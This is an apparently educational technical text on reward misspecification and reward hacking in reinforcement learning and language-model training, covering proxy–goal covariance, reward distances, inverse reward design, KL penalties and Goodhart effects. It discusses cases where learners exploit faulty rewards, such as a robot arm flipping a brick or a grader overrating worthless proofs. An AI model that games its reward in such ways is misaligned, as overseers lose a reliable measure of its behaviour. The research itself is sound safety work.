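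The scores for the intended and observed behaviours should both use the discount factor that the learner trains with. Suppose the intended behaviour earns 10 at the hundredth step and the observed one earns 0.05 at every step. Without discounting, the totals over 100 steps are 10 and 5, so the intended behaviour scores higher and the slope appears to be at fault. At a discount factor of 0.95, the totals are about 0.06 and 0.99, so the observed behaviour scores higher and the maximum is at fault for this learner.

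A difference between two behaviours' average returns may also be due to chance. If returns have a standard deviation of 2 and the developer runs each behaviour 25 times, the difference has a standard error of about 0.57, so a difference of half a unit doesn't show which behaviour has the higher expected return.

### Starting from good behaviour

The developer can also put the learner at the intended behaviour and resume training. In the row of five, a learner placed at the fifth behaviour moves away under reward A and stays there under reward B.

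If the proxy reward rises as the learner abandons good behaviour, the reward function probably has a wrong maximum. If the proxy reward falls, the reward doesn't explain the change in behaviour, and the training method is the more likely cause, perhaps because its steps are too large or its estimates of future reward start out untrained.

To run this test, the developer has to install the good behaviour, usually by training the network to imitate demonstrations. Where that's too hard, they can start the learner in situations that good behaviour would produce. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, did this with a simulated robot arm that had to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. With a reward only for a finished stack, the arm learned nothing when both bricks started on the table. When the researchers started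 episodes at random points along a trained controller's successful runs, every agent learned to stack within a million steps. The reward was the same in both cases, so a wrong maximum doesn't explain the earlier failure. (The training episodes were also shorter in the successful version, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.)

A learner that stays put is weaker evidence than one that leaves. Under reward D, for example, a learner at the fifth behaviour stays there even though the maximum is wrong.

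### Strengthening the search

A stronger search tends to overcome a misleading slope but worsen the effects of a wrong maximum. To tell which fault is present, the developer might use a larger network, train for longer or make the learner explore more, then grade the results by the goal. Pan and colleagues' traffic networks, which stopped merging once they were large enough, are an example of a stronger search worsening the effects of a wrong maximum.

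With language models, best-of-N sampling strengthens the search with little compute. In the earlier theorem example, the model writes a complete proof once in 1,000 attempts. A batch of 5,000 attempts has a 99.3% chance of containing one, so the highest-scoring attempt is almost always a complete proof, even though policy gradient would stall for thousands of units of time. If the highest-scoring attempt were bad, the grader's maximum would be wrong, at least among the outputs the model can produce in practice.

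A modest increase in strength may change nothing under either fault. In the theorem example, doubling the training time from 15 units to 30 would leave the model still writing proofs with a gap. Improvement also doesn't prove the maximum is right. Under reward E, a search that compares all five behaviours moves from the first to the fourth, which is much better by the goal but still not the best.

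The table shows the results for four rewards. The learner starts at the third behaviour under reward D and at the second under the others.

| | Reward A | Reward B | Reward D | Reward E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards, 1st to 5th | 1, 2, 3, 5, 2 | 3, 2, 1, 4, 6 | 6, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3, 2, 1, 6, 4 |
| Learner ends at | 4th | 1st | 5th | 1st |
| Score there, and at the 5th | 5 and 2 | 3 and 6 | 4 and 4 | 3 and 4 |
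| Restarted at the 5th | moves to 4th | stays | stays | moves to 4th |
| Search of all five ends at | 4th | 5th | 1st | 4th |

Only the stronger search shows that reward D is faulty. With reward E, scoring the two behaviours shows the misleading slope, and restarting the learner shows the wrong maximum.

### The covariance of reward and goal

The tests so far concern where a learner ends up. A developer can also use the covariance of the proxy and the goal to tell whether the next bit of training will help or hurt. The covariance is positive if outputs with above-average reward tend to have above-average goal value, and negative if they tend to have below-average goal value.

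Suppose training tilts the policy slightly towards reward by multiplying the probability of each output y by exp(εR(y)), where ε is a small number, and then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π_ε(y) = π(y) exp(εR(y)) / Z(ε).

Here Z(ε) is the sum of π(z) exp(εR(z)) over all outputs z. The logarithm of π_ε(y) is log π(y) + εR(y) − log Z(ε). At ε = 0, log Z(ε) grows at a rate equal to the average reward, R̄. So the logarithm of the probability grows at the rate R(y) − R̄, and the probability itself grows at the rate

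π(y) × (R(y) − R̄).

The average goal value is the sum of π(y)G(y). It therefore changes at a rate equal to the sum of

π(y) × (R(y) − R̄) × G(y)

over all outputs. This equals the average of R × G minus the average of R times the average of G, which is the covariance of R and G under the current policy.

For policies that choose evenly among some of the five behaviours, the calculation looks like this.

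| Reward and behaviours | Average R | Average G | Average R × G | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, all five | 3.2 | 3 | 11.2 | +1.6 |
| B, first three | 2 | 2 | 3.33 | −0.67 |
| A, all five | 2.6 | 3 | 8.8 | +1.0 |
| A, last two | 3.5 | 4.5 | 15 | −0.75 |

With ε = 0.1, the formula predicts that tilting towards reward B will raise the average goal value by 0.16 if the policy uses all five behaviours, and lower it by 0.067 if the policy uses only the first three. The actual changes are +0.174 and −0.067.

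A developer can't tell which fault a reward has from the sign of the covariance. Both rewards have a positive covariance over all five behaviours and a negative one over some of them, although A has a wrong maximum and B doesn't. A negative covariance means a little more optimisation from the current policy will do harm. To find out why, the developer has to score the intended behaviour.

*Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies the same derivative to a student language model that learns to copy a teacher. The student's "reward" for a token is how much more probable the token is under the teacher than under the student, on a logarithmic scale. If this reward covaries negatively with the token's real value, every small enough step brings the student closer to the teacher but makes its output worse. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) extends the point to a series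 of tilts. The proxy keeps rising while the true value stalls or falls, as long as the tilting score's covariance is positive with the proxy and zero or negative with the true value.

For larger steps, *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) gives an exact formula: the change in the goal equals the covariance between the goal and the factor by which the tilt multiplies each output's probability. That factor grows exponentially with reward, so a few high-scoring outputs dominate the result when the tilt is large.

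### When a sharper proxy helps, and when it stops helping

In success conditioning, a simple training method, the developer collects attempts, keeps the successful ones and trains the policy to imitate them. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) analyses the case where the developer uses a proxy to judge which attempts succeeded. In a one-step choice, the average goal value then changes by exactly the covariance divided by the average proxy score. Suppose a policy chooses evenly among the five behaviours, and the developer keeps each attempt with a probability proportional to reward B. The average goal value rises by 1.6/3.2 = 0.5, from 3 to 3.5.

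Russo's formula gives the ratio of the gain from conditioning on a proxy to the gain from conditioning on the true reward. This ratio is the correlation between proxy and goal, multiplied by the proxy's relative spread (how widely its scores vary compared with their average) and divided by the true reward's relative spread. A proxy can therefore give a larger gain than the true reward for one step if its relative spread is larger and it stays correlated enough with the goal.

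Russo illustrates this with 100 slot machines that pay between 0 and 1. One pays 0.9 on average, and its payouts are rarely far from that. The other 99 pay 0.5 on average, but their payouts are usually close to 0 or 1. The proxy counts a payout as a success if it exceeds a threshold.

| Threshold | Good machine exceeds it | Typical other machine exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 92% | 30% |
| 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% |

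With the lower threshold, the good machine succeeds about three times as often as a typical other machine. Its average payout is less than twice as high (0.9 versus 0.5), so the policy would learn faster from the proxy than from the true reward. With the higher threshold, the volatile machines succeed more often, and imitating successes makes the policy worse. In Russo's simulation, too, moderately high thresholds worked better than the true reward, and very high ones lowered performance. The higher threshold also creates a wrong maximum, which the developer could find by scoring the good machine under the proxy.

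### Where the covariance misleads

To estimate the covariance, the developer needs a sample of outputs from the current policy, each with a proxy score and a goal score. People might grade a few hundred answers. The sample won't include very rare outputs, even those that may become important later in training. This is why most of Pan and colleagues' faulty proxies could correlate well with the true reward.

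If a learner has settled on a single behaviour, the covariance is zero, because nothing varies. The developer then has to use an earlier, more varied version of the policy.

The derivation also assumes that training tilts the policy, and plain policy gradient does something slightly different. As Shang and colleagues' formula for the logits showed, each output's gain is also proportional to its current probability. In the simple case of independent logits, the average goal value therefore changes at a rate equal to the sum of

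π(y)² × (R(y) − R̄) × (G(y) − Ḡ),

where Ḡ is the average goal value. Squaring the probabilities gives common outputs much more weight, and this can reverse the sign.

In the theorem example with a worthless proof at 0.8, the ordinary covariance is about +0.0036, so a slight tilt would raise the goal value. The sum with squared probabilities is about −0.00003, so policy gradient lowers the goal value. Neither formula includes interactions between similar outputs. The most dependable version of the test is probably to train briefly and grade samples from before and after.

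### Eight checks on rewards for driving

Developers can catch some faults before they train anything. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, propose eight sanity checks for reward functions and apply them to 19 published papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They studied ten of these papers in detail, often by writing to the authors. In their view, failing any of the first four checks shows that something is wrong with the reward, and failing any of the last four is a warning.

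| What to look for | What they found |
|---|---|
| Rewards for how to behave rather than for outcomes, with no guarantee that they're safe | Clearly present in 13 of 19 papers, arguably in 2 more |
| A worse drive scores above a better one | 7 of 9 rewards scored a crash halfway above staying parked |
| The reward accepts too much risk | All 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk teenager has |
| Learned behaviour exploits a loophole | No catastrophic case, but one car stuck to the centre of the track |
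| An important outcome is missing | Example: passenger comfort |
| Two terms count the same outcome | Example: penalties for collisions and for repair costs |
| The designers tuned the reward until the agent did well | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| The paper doesn't fully specify the problem | 9 of 10 papers |

The risk check uses an indifference point, where driving and staying parked are worth the same. Suppose a car earns 1 for each kilometre of a 10-kilometre trip and loses 20 if it crashes. A successful trip is worth 10, a crash halfway is worth 5 − 20 = −15, and staying parked is worth 0. This reward passes the crash comparison, because −15 is below 0. But if the car succeeds with probability p, driving is worth 10p − 15(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0.6. At that point there are three successful trips for every two crashes, or two crashes in 40 kilometres. Driving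 therefore scores higher than staying parked as long as the car averages more than 20 kilometres between crashes.

By this measure, a car could crash at 2,000 times the rate that Knox and colleagues roughly estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old American drivers and still be acceptable under the strictest of the nine published rewards. One of the nine came from work on a racing game, so real-world safety standards don't apply to it.

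The crash comparison and the loophole check both resemble scoring the intended behaviour. To confirm a loophole, Knox and colleagues suggest taking an observed run, changing it just enough to remove the bad behaviour, and comparing the two returns. Their calculations left out discounting, although agents in nearly all the papers were trained with it. They therefore evaluated the rewards as problem statements, and the agents may have maximised different scores.

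Of the eight closely studied papers that clearly rewarded how to behave, only three reported the agents' returns. The others used different measures of performance, so when an agent crashed a lot, a reader couldn't tell whether the reward was bad or the agent had optimised it poorly. Tuning a reward by trial and error causes similar confusion, because the designer may be compensating for one algorithm's weaknesses.

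Making a reward function pass the risk check can give it a misleading slope. If the penalty for crashes is realistic, a system that has just begun training may correctly learn that it drives too badly to drive at all, and then never move. Knox and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and reply that designers should start with a better policy or add temporary rewards, rather than make the crash penalty too small.

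### Distances between reward functions

If the designer can write down the true reward, at least for a test environment, they can compare it with the proxy directly. Comparing the raw numbers is misleading, because different rewards can rank policies the same way. Multiplying a reward by 100, for example, doesn't change the ranking. Some additions to a reward don't change it either, because whatever a policy gains from them at one step it loses at another.

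EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2020, removes these irrelevant differences first. It converts both rewards to a standard form, measures the correlation ρ between them over a chosen distribution of states and actions, and reports the distance √((1 − ρ)/2). *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of measures that also account for how the environment responds to actions. A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains that, in a version that runs from 0 to 1, values near 1 mean nearly opposite rankings and almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart.

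Skalse and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance limits the damage from optimising the proxy. If the proxy ranks policy B at least as high as policy A, then switching from A to B lowers the true return by at most a constant times the distance, as a share of the range of true returns. They also prove a converse, that if the distance is large, some such switch causes a large loss. EPIC lacks the first guarantee in this form, because its limit depends on the size of the rewards instead of the range of returns that policies can achieve.

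In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, EPIC's distance had a correlation of 0.778 with the loss from optimising the wrong reward, and the comparable STARC measure had a correlation of 0.856. Estimates in larger environments can be rough. In a simulated arm-reaching task, the STARC distance between the true reward and an equivalent one should have been 0 but came out at about 0.9, on a scale that goes up to 2. The measure still ranked four altered rewards in the expected order.

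A small distance can therefore rule out a wrong maximum, but not a misleading slope. For a one-step choice like the row of five behaviours, EPIC and one version of STARC both reduce to √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation when all five behaviours are equally likely. Reward A is 0.49 from the goal and reward B is 0.41. If the row is rearranged so that the fourth behaviour is next to the first, a learner at the first behaviour under reward B can step up from a reward of 3 to 4 and go on to the fifth behaviour, so the slope no longer traps it. The distance is still 0.41, because the formula doesn't depend on which behaviours are neighbours.

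Shang and colleagues make the same criticism of reward distances for policy gradient. For example, dividing every reward by 100 slows training, but the distance between the original and scaled rewards is zero.

This limitation is partly deliberate. Skalse and colleagues want to evaluate a reward without training on it, because training is expensive and a bad result might come from either the reward or the optimiser. To isolate the reward's contribution, their measure has to leave out everything that depends on the learner.

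### Accuracy that ignores harmless mistakes

Developers usually have no true reward function to compare a language model's reward model with, so they test it on human preferences. Ranking accuracy is the share of examples in which the preferred answer scores higher than every rejected one. Shang and colleagues' harm-aware accuracy also counts an example as correct if every rejected answer scores below the language model's current average reward for that prompt, because policy gradient generally doesn't make such answers more probable.

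Suppose the average reward is 0.2. If the preferred answer scores 0.1 and the rejected one 0.15, the ranking is a mistake under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy. If they score 0.4 and 0.5, it is a mistake under both measures. Harm-aware accuracy is sometimes too lenient. In the first case, the preferred answer is also below average, so training will tend to discourage it.

To test the measure, Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, using a separate reward model to stand in for the goal. They checked how well each kind of accuracy predicted which reward models would produce the largest gains. Harm-aware accuracy usually did better than ordinary accuracy. Picking the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also usually led to a better choice than picking the one with the highest ordinary accuracy. Giving more weight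 to answers that the language model was likely to produce didn't help consistently.

Even so, the rank correlations with the actual gains were all below 0.4, and some were negative. Developers can't yet rely on either kind of accuracy score to predict whether a reward model will work well in training, and a short training run is likely to be more informative.

### The robot that flipped a block

One of the best-known examples of reward hacking is hard to classify. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. If this height was the whole reward, the maximum was at fault, because stacking earned no more than flipping. With blocks of the same size, either action leaves the bottom face about one block above the table.

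The example comes from the brick-stacking experiments of Popov and colleagues, who list rewards of 0.125 for reaching the brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1.00 for stacking it. The grasping reward was a fixed amount for lifting the brick at least 3 centimetres above the table, but flipping the brick also earned it because the calculation used the wrong reference point on the brick.

The arm could collect these rewards at every step of a 150-step episode. If it flipped the brick at once and collected the grasping reward until the end, it would earn 0.25 × 150 = 37.5. Popov and colleagues describe policies with an average return above 100 as stacking reliably. One version of the reward also gave more, up to 0.5 a step, for bringing a grasped brick close to the other one. If a flipped brick qualified for that too, and the larger reward replaced the grasping reward instead of adding to it, the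 arm could earn at most 0.5 × 150 = 75 by flipping it.

With these reward amounts, stacking scores well above flipping, so the fault is in the slope. The faulty reference point gave flipping a middling score even though it was worthless, and the learner stopped there because flipping was much easier to find than stacking. Another failure in the same experiments fits this reading. Some agents held the brick but didn't stack it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began, leaving a dip like the one in reward B.

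The diagnosis isn't certain. Popov and colleagues give no measured return for flipping, and they don't say which version of the reward the arm was training on when it flipped the brick. Heavy discounting could also make flipping score higher than stacking. If flipping takes 20 steps and stacking takes 60, this happens at any discount factor below about 0.965. But unless the reward or the discounting was unusual in one of these ways, the reward had a misleading slope, and the usual description of the case as a wrong maximum is mistaken.

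## Correcting or containing a wrong maximum

A developer who finds a wrong maximum can try to correct it by changing the reward so that the highest-scoring behaviour is a good one. For example, reward A gives the five behaviours 1, 2, 3, 5 and 2, and raising the last value to 6 would correct its maximum. The developer can also leave the reward unchanged and keep the learner away from the behaviour that scores highest. Reward D has its maximum at the worst behaviour, but this does no harm if the learner starts at the third behaviour and only ever looks one place away.

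Correcting a wrong maximum requires new information about the goal. Containing it can require less information, but the learner also loses any good behaviour that containment puts out of reach.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

People usually write a reward with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who builds a robot to cross lawns and dirt paths. She rewards it for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. She never thinks about lava, so her reward gives lava an arbitrary value, and the robot may drive into it.

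Inverse reward design treats Alice's reward as evidence about her goal instead of as the goal itself. It assumes that she was more likely to write a reward if it produces good behaviour, by her own standards, in the environment she had in mind. The probability that her true reward is w is then proportional to

P(w) × exp(λ × V(w)) / Z(w).

P(w) is the probability of w before seeing Alice's reward. V(w) is the value, according to w, of the behaviour that her reward produces in the training environment. A larger λ means a more reliable designer. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward she could have written, so it accounts for how well she could have done with a different one.

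Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one across six squares of dirt and the other across three of grass. Alice could have written any of four rewards, and her goal could be any of the same four, each equally likely at first. All four give −1 for a square of dirt, and λ is 1.

| Candidate | Grass | Lava | Route it produces in training | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
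| The one Alice wrote | −3 | −1 | Dirt | 32% |
| Lava is terrible | −3 | −20 | Dirt | 32% |
| Lava is wonderful | −3 | +18 | Dirt | 32% |
| Grass is harmless | −1 | −1 | Grass | 4% |

Alice's reward produces the dirt route, which is worth −6 under every candidate. Under the first three, she couldn't have done better. If grass were harmless, she could have got −3 by writing the fourth reward, which makes that candidate unlikely. But the training map has no lava, so her choice gives no information about lava.

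The robot is then given a new map, where the direct route has two squares of dirt and one of lava, and the detour has seven squares of dirt. Alice's reward gives −3 for the direct route and −7 for the detour. Averaging over the four candidates doesn't help, because the average value of lava is still −1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot plan for the worst plausible candidate. The direct route could be worth −22, so the robot takes the detour.

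"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on simulated maps where lava, absent in training, covered 5% of the squares. A robot using the method avoided lava far more often than one that followed the stated reward literally, even in a harder version with 50 raw measurements of each square and no label for lava. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could label lava as a target. The other robot had a harder inference problem, because the routes it had to explain were planned using the classifier's labels, while the reward it inferred was a weighted sum of the raw measurements. In another test, two sensors agreed during training but disagreed later, and the robot using inverse reward design went to a target that both sensors recognised.

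*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the calculation takes as given the stated reward, the rewards the designer could have chosen, and how the agent behaves under each. It also needs a prior over true rewards. If the prior gives no weight to anything close to the real goal, the method can't find it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used rewards that are weighted sums of features, and warn that such a reward probably couldn't express Alice's goal if the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values.

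Inverse reward design also assumes that the reward works in the environment it was written for. Suppose a traffic designer rewards average speed, and the best policy in the training simulation leaves a car waiting on the slip road forever, as Pan and colleagues' larger networks did. Inverse reward design would treat the waiting car as evidence of what the designer wanted. It can therefore correct a maximum that goes wrong in new situations, but not one that was already wrong in training. Worst-case planning also avoids good surprises along with bad ones, so the robot would have taken the detour even if the unfamiliar squares had been gold.

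### Feedback on what the learner does next

People often can't say everything they want in advance, but they can recognise a bad result when they see one. In *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) identifies incentives that change over time as one theoretical solution to an incomplete proxy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content recommender shows how this could work. Under a fixed reward for revenue and engagement, it went past the best state, where all four attributes are 5 and utility is 20, and reached a state with a utility of about 14.1.

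Suppose instead that the designers check the result whenever the two rewarded attributes reach 5.5. By then the other two, diversity and well-being, have fallen to about 4.44, and utility is 19.9. The designers then reward diversity and well-being until those reach 5.5, and switch back. Utility never falls below 19.9. If they wait until the rewarded attributes reach 7, utility falls to 16 before they change the reward.

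The designers need to know only which attributes are currently too low, which is much less than a full description of the goal. But they do have to notice when one is too low. In the original example, they left well-being out of the reward because it was so hard to measure, and checking it would be just as hard. The harm must also be reversible.

With a learned reward model, developers can collect new human judgements on the policy's latest outputs and retrain the model on them. This helps because the reward model's mistakes become easier to find as the policy exploits them. If one in 10,000 outputs is a worthless answer that the reward model overrates, a sample of 500 has a 5% chance of including one. Once training has raised the share to one in 100, the chance is 99%.

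### Why the goal rises before it falls

Containment works only if the learner can do some good before it does harm. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues give a geometric explanation of why performance on the goal often rises for a while and then falls.

Each policy can be described by its occupancy measure, which lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying each frequency by its reward and adding the results gives the policy's return. Each policy is therefore a point in space, and the reward function gives a direction in which return increases. The points for all available policies fill a shape with flat sides.

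A learner that follows the steepest path moves in the proxy's direction until it reaches a side of the shape, then slides along that side in whatever direction still raises the proxy. If the learner starts inside the shape and the angle between proxy and goal is less than 90 degrees, both rise until it reaches the side. After that, the goal may rise or fall.

Suppose two coordinates, x and y, describe every policy, and the learner starts at (0, 0). The proxy is x and the goal is 0.6x + 0.8y, so their directions are about 53 degrees apart. One side of the shape lies along the line x + y/2 = 1, and another lies along y = −1.

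| Position | Proxy | Goal: 0.6x + 0.8y | A different goal: 0.6x − 0.8y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reaches a side, (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Proxy's maximum, (1.5, −1) | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.7 |

The goal falls after the turn because the slide raises x a little by lowering y a lot. The goal in the last column is at the same angle to the proxy but keeps rising, so the proxy and the angle alone aren't enough to predict whether a goal will fall.

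Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 experiments in small simulated environments, such as grids, trees and randomly generated worlds with up to 512 states. In 19.3% of the experiments, performance on the goal rose and then fell.

### A rule for stopping in time

Suppose the developer doesn't know the goal but does know that its angle to the proxy is at most θ. Karwowski and colleagues' rule is to stop before the first step for which

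(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy).

The distance is the straight-line distance between the two policies' occupancy measures. The length is the length of the proxy's reward vector without the components that don't affect how the proxy ranks policies.

The rule follows from the angle between the step and the proxy. The cosine of this angle is the gain per unit of distance divided by the length of the proxy. If the angle is more than 90° − θ, some goal within θ of the proxy falls during the step. Since the cosine of 90° − θ is sin θ, this happens when the cosine of the angle is less than sin θ.

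In the example, the proxy has length 1 and sin 53° is about 0.8, so the threshold is about 0.8. The first stretch gains 1 per unit of distance, so the learner continues. The slide gains only 0.45 per unit, so the learner stops at (1, 0), where the goal value is 0.6. If the developer knew that the angle was at most 20°, the threshold would be 0.34 and the learner could safely continue to the proxy's maximum.

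Each step the learner takes is guaranteed not to lower its score on any goal within θ of the proxy. On the steepest path, the gain per unit of distance never increases, so once one step fails the test, every later step fails too. Karwowski and colleagues prove that stopping before the first failing step gives the best worst-case result of any point on the path.

However, the rule can give up much of the true reward. If the true goal is the one in the last column, stopping at (1, 0) gives up 1.1 out of 1.7. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall, but the average loss of true reward ranged from 10% in random worlds to 44% in grids with a cliff. The true reward would have fallen without the rule in only about a fifth of the experiments, so in most of them the rule gave up reward without preventing a fall. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method where avoiding a fall is essential.

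A developer also needs a reliable value for θ. They could estimate it by having experts score a sample of behaviour, but if the true angle is larger than their bound, the guarantee no longer holds. Calculating occupancy measures in large environments also takes a lot of compute.

The rule can also be used to decide when to ask for more feedback. In another algorithm by Karwowski and colleagues, the learner reaches the point where the rule would stop it, but instead pauses to obtain a better proxy with a smaller bound on the angle. They prove that this leads to the best policy for the true goal, provided the bound eventually shrinks to zero. The result assumes a source of feedback that can keep improving the proxy indefinitely and can report how accurate each version is.

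### KL penalties

Developers commonly use a KL penalty to keep a language model close to its starting policy π₀. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum over all outputs y of

π(y) × log(π(y) / π₀(y)).

It is zero if the two policies are the same. For a policy that always gives one output, it is the logarithm of 1/π₀(y), or about 6.9 if the starting policy gave that output once in 1,000 attempts. Training then maximises

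average proxy reward − β × KL divergence.

The best policy for this combined objective gives each output a probability proportional to π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β). This is the tilted policy from the previous section with ε = 1/β, so a smaller β gives a stronger tilt.

Suppose a model starts with right answers 10% of the time, ordinary wrong answers almost 90% of the time, and one particular worthless answer 0.01% of the time. The proxy correctly gives 1 to right answers and 0 to ordinary wrong ones, but it gives 2 to the worthless answer. The goal value is the share of right answers.

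| β | Right answers | Overrated worthless answer | Average proxy reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 0.01% | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.06% | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.25 | 82% | 4.5% | 0.91 | 1.7 |
| 0.2 | 83% | 12% | 1.07 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 96% | 1.96 | 8.7 |

The penalty doesn't move the proxy's own maximum, which is still at the worthless answer. It changes the maximum of the combined objective, which is good for some values of β and terrible for others. The proxy reward rises all the way down the table, so the developer can't use it to choose β. They have to grade outputs from policies trained with different values.

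Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models. One reward model, which they called the gold model, stood in for the goal. They trained proxies to imitate it, optimised against the proxies and tracked the gold score. For reinforcement learning, their curve for the gold score is

d × (a − b log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b depend on the size of the proxy and its training data. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at e times that distance. So whatever a and b are, a policy that goes about 7.4 times as far as the peak, in KL divergence, has lost everything it gained.

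Gao and colleagues also found that, at a given KL divergence, a KL penalty raised the policy's proxy score but did not measurably raise its gold score. In their experiments, then, the penalty could limit how far the policy moved without making the movement more useful. Stopping training early can do the same.

Later work found similar curves elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They propose a new law that accounts for how much preference data the proxy learned from, and report that it explains 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

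### When extreme errors are too cheap

A KL penalty makes rare outputs expensive, but a small chance of an enormous reward can still be a bargain. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy as the true value plus an error, and show that the result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, or formally if

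exp(tx) × P(error > x)

grows without limit for every t above zero. Otherwise it is light-tailed, as a normal distribution is.

Suppose the chance that an output's error exceeds t is 1/t³, for t ≥ 1. For a high threshold t, a policy can produce outputs with errors above t with probability 1/t instead of 1/t³, leaving relative probabilities otherwise unchanged.

| Threshold t | Chance before | Chance after | Rise in average reward | KL divergence |
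|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 1.5 | 0.082 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 0.0017 |

The gain stays the same while the penalty shrinks towards zero, so the policy can increase the gain and still keep the penalty small. If the error exceeds 10,000 once in 1,000 outputs, the average reward rises by 15 at a KL divergence of only 0.02. If the error is instead normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a rise of 1.5 requires a KL divergence of at least 1.1, and a rise of 15 requires at least 112.

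Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed proxy reward, some policies get an arbitrarily high reward while their KL divergence from the starting policy stays close to zero. If the true value is light-tailed, such a small change can't raise it noticeably.

Kwa and colleagues prove that the true value grows without limit as β shrinks if the errors are light-tailed rather than heavy-tailed, the errors are independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a forum post, explains why the tails matter. If value and error are both normal, extreme values of either are very rare, so a high total usually combines a moderate amount of each. With equal spreads, outputs that score 10 have an average true value of 5. If the error has a much heavier tail than the value, a very high total is almost all error.

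Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose true values and errors are both light-tailed but not independent. True values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Errors average zero for outputs of every quality, but their standard deviation is 2 for mediocre outputs, with true values between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre outputs. As the selection gets stricter, the average true value approaches 1, the top of the mediocre range, instead of growing without limit.

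Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, built on language models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly normal, and so did one model's scores for 30,000 random strings. The other model's scores for random strings were harder to classify. A search for high-scoring strings found none that would raise the average reward much for a small KL divergence. Using the best one 1% of the time would raise the average by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13. They couldn't search all possible strings, though, and future rewards may behave differently.

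This leaves the falling curves of 2022 unexplained, since light-tailed, independent errors shouldn't cause a fall. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably aren't independent of quality. They also point out that training may never find the extreme policies in their proof.

A developer can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward. But if the goal itself has extreme values, a cap creates a new fault. For example, capped rewards can give a trading agent the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

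### Penalising where the policy goes

A small change in an agent's actions can take it somewhere completely different. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore propose penalising changes in the occupancy measure, which includes the states a policy visits. They also replace KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, which is the sum of

(new frequency)² / (old frequency)

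over all states and actions, minus 1.

Suppose a car makes a trip of 1,000 steps. At the first step, the base policy turns left 99% of the time and right 1% of the time, and the two roads never meet again. A new policy always turns right but otherwise drives the same way. The two policies differ only at the first step, so the KL divergence per step is log(100)/1,000, or about 0.005. But the new policy visits every state on the right-hand road 100 times as often as the base policy does. The KL divergence between the occupancy measures is 4.6, and the chi-squared divergence is 99.

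Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions of the base policy. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under that policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward, plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. A new policy can raise the average remainder by at most the square root of its chi-squared divergence, χ². So

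gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r.

If r is 0.8, a policy that raises the proxy by 1 at a divergence of 1 must raise the true reward by at least 0.5. At a divergence of 4, the lower bound for the same rise in the proxy is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

This is a partial reply to the heavy-tail argument. Kwa and colleagues note that KL divergence has the same weakness when it compares occupancy measures. Chi-squared divergence is about 100, 1,000 and 10,000 for the three policies in the table of thresholds, so the penalty rises instead of falling as the policies become more extreme. This protection requires the errors to have finite variance under the base policy, which the heaviest-tailed errors lack.

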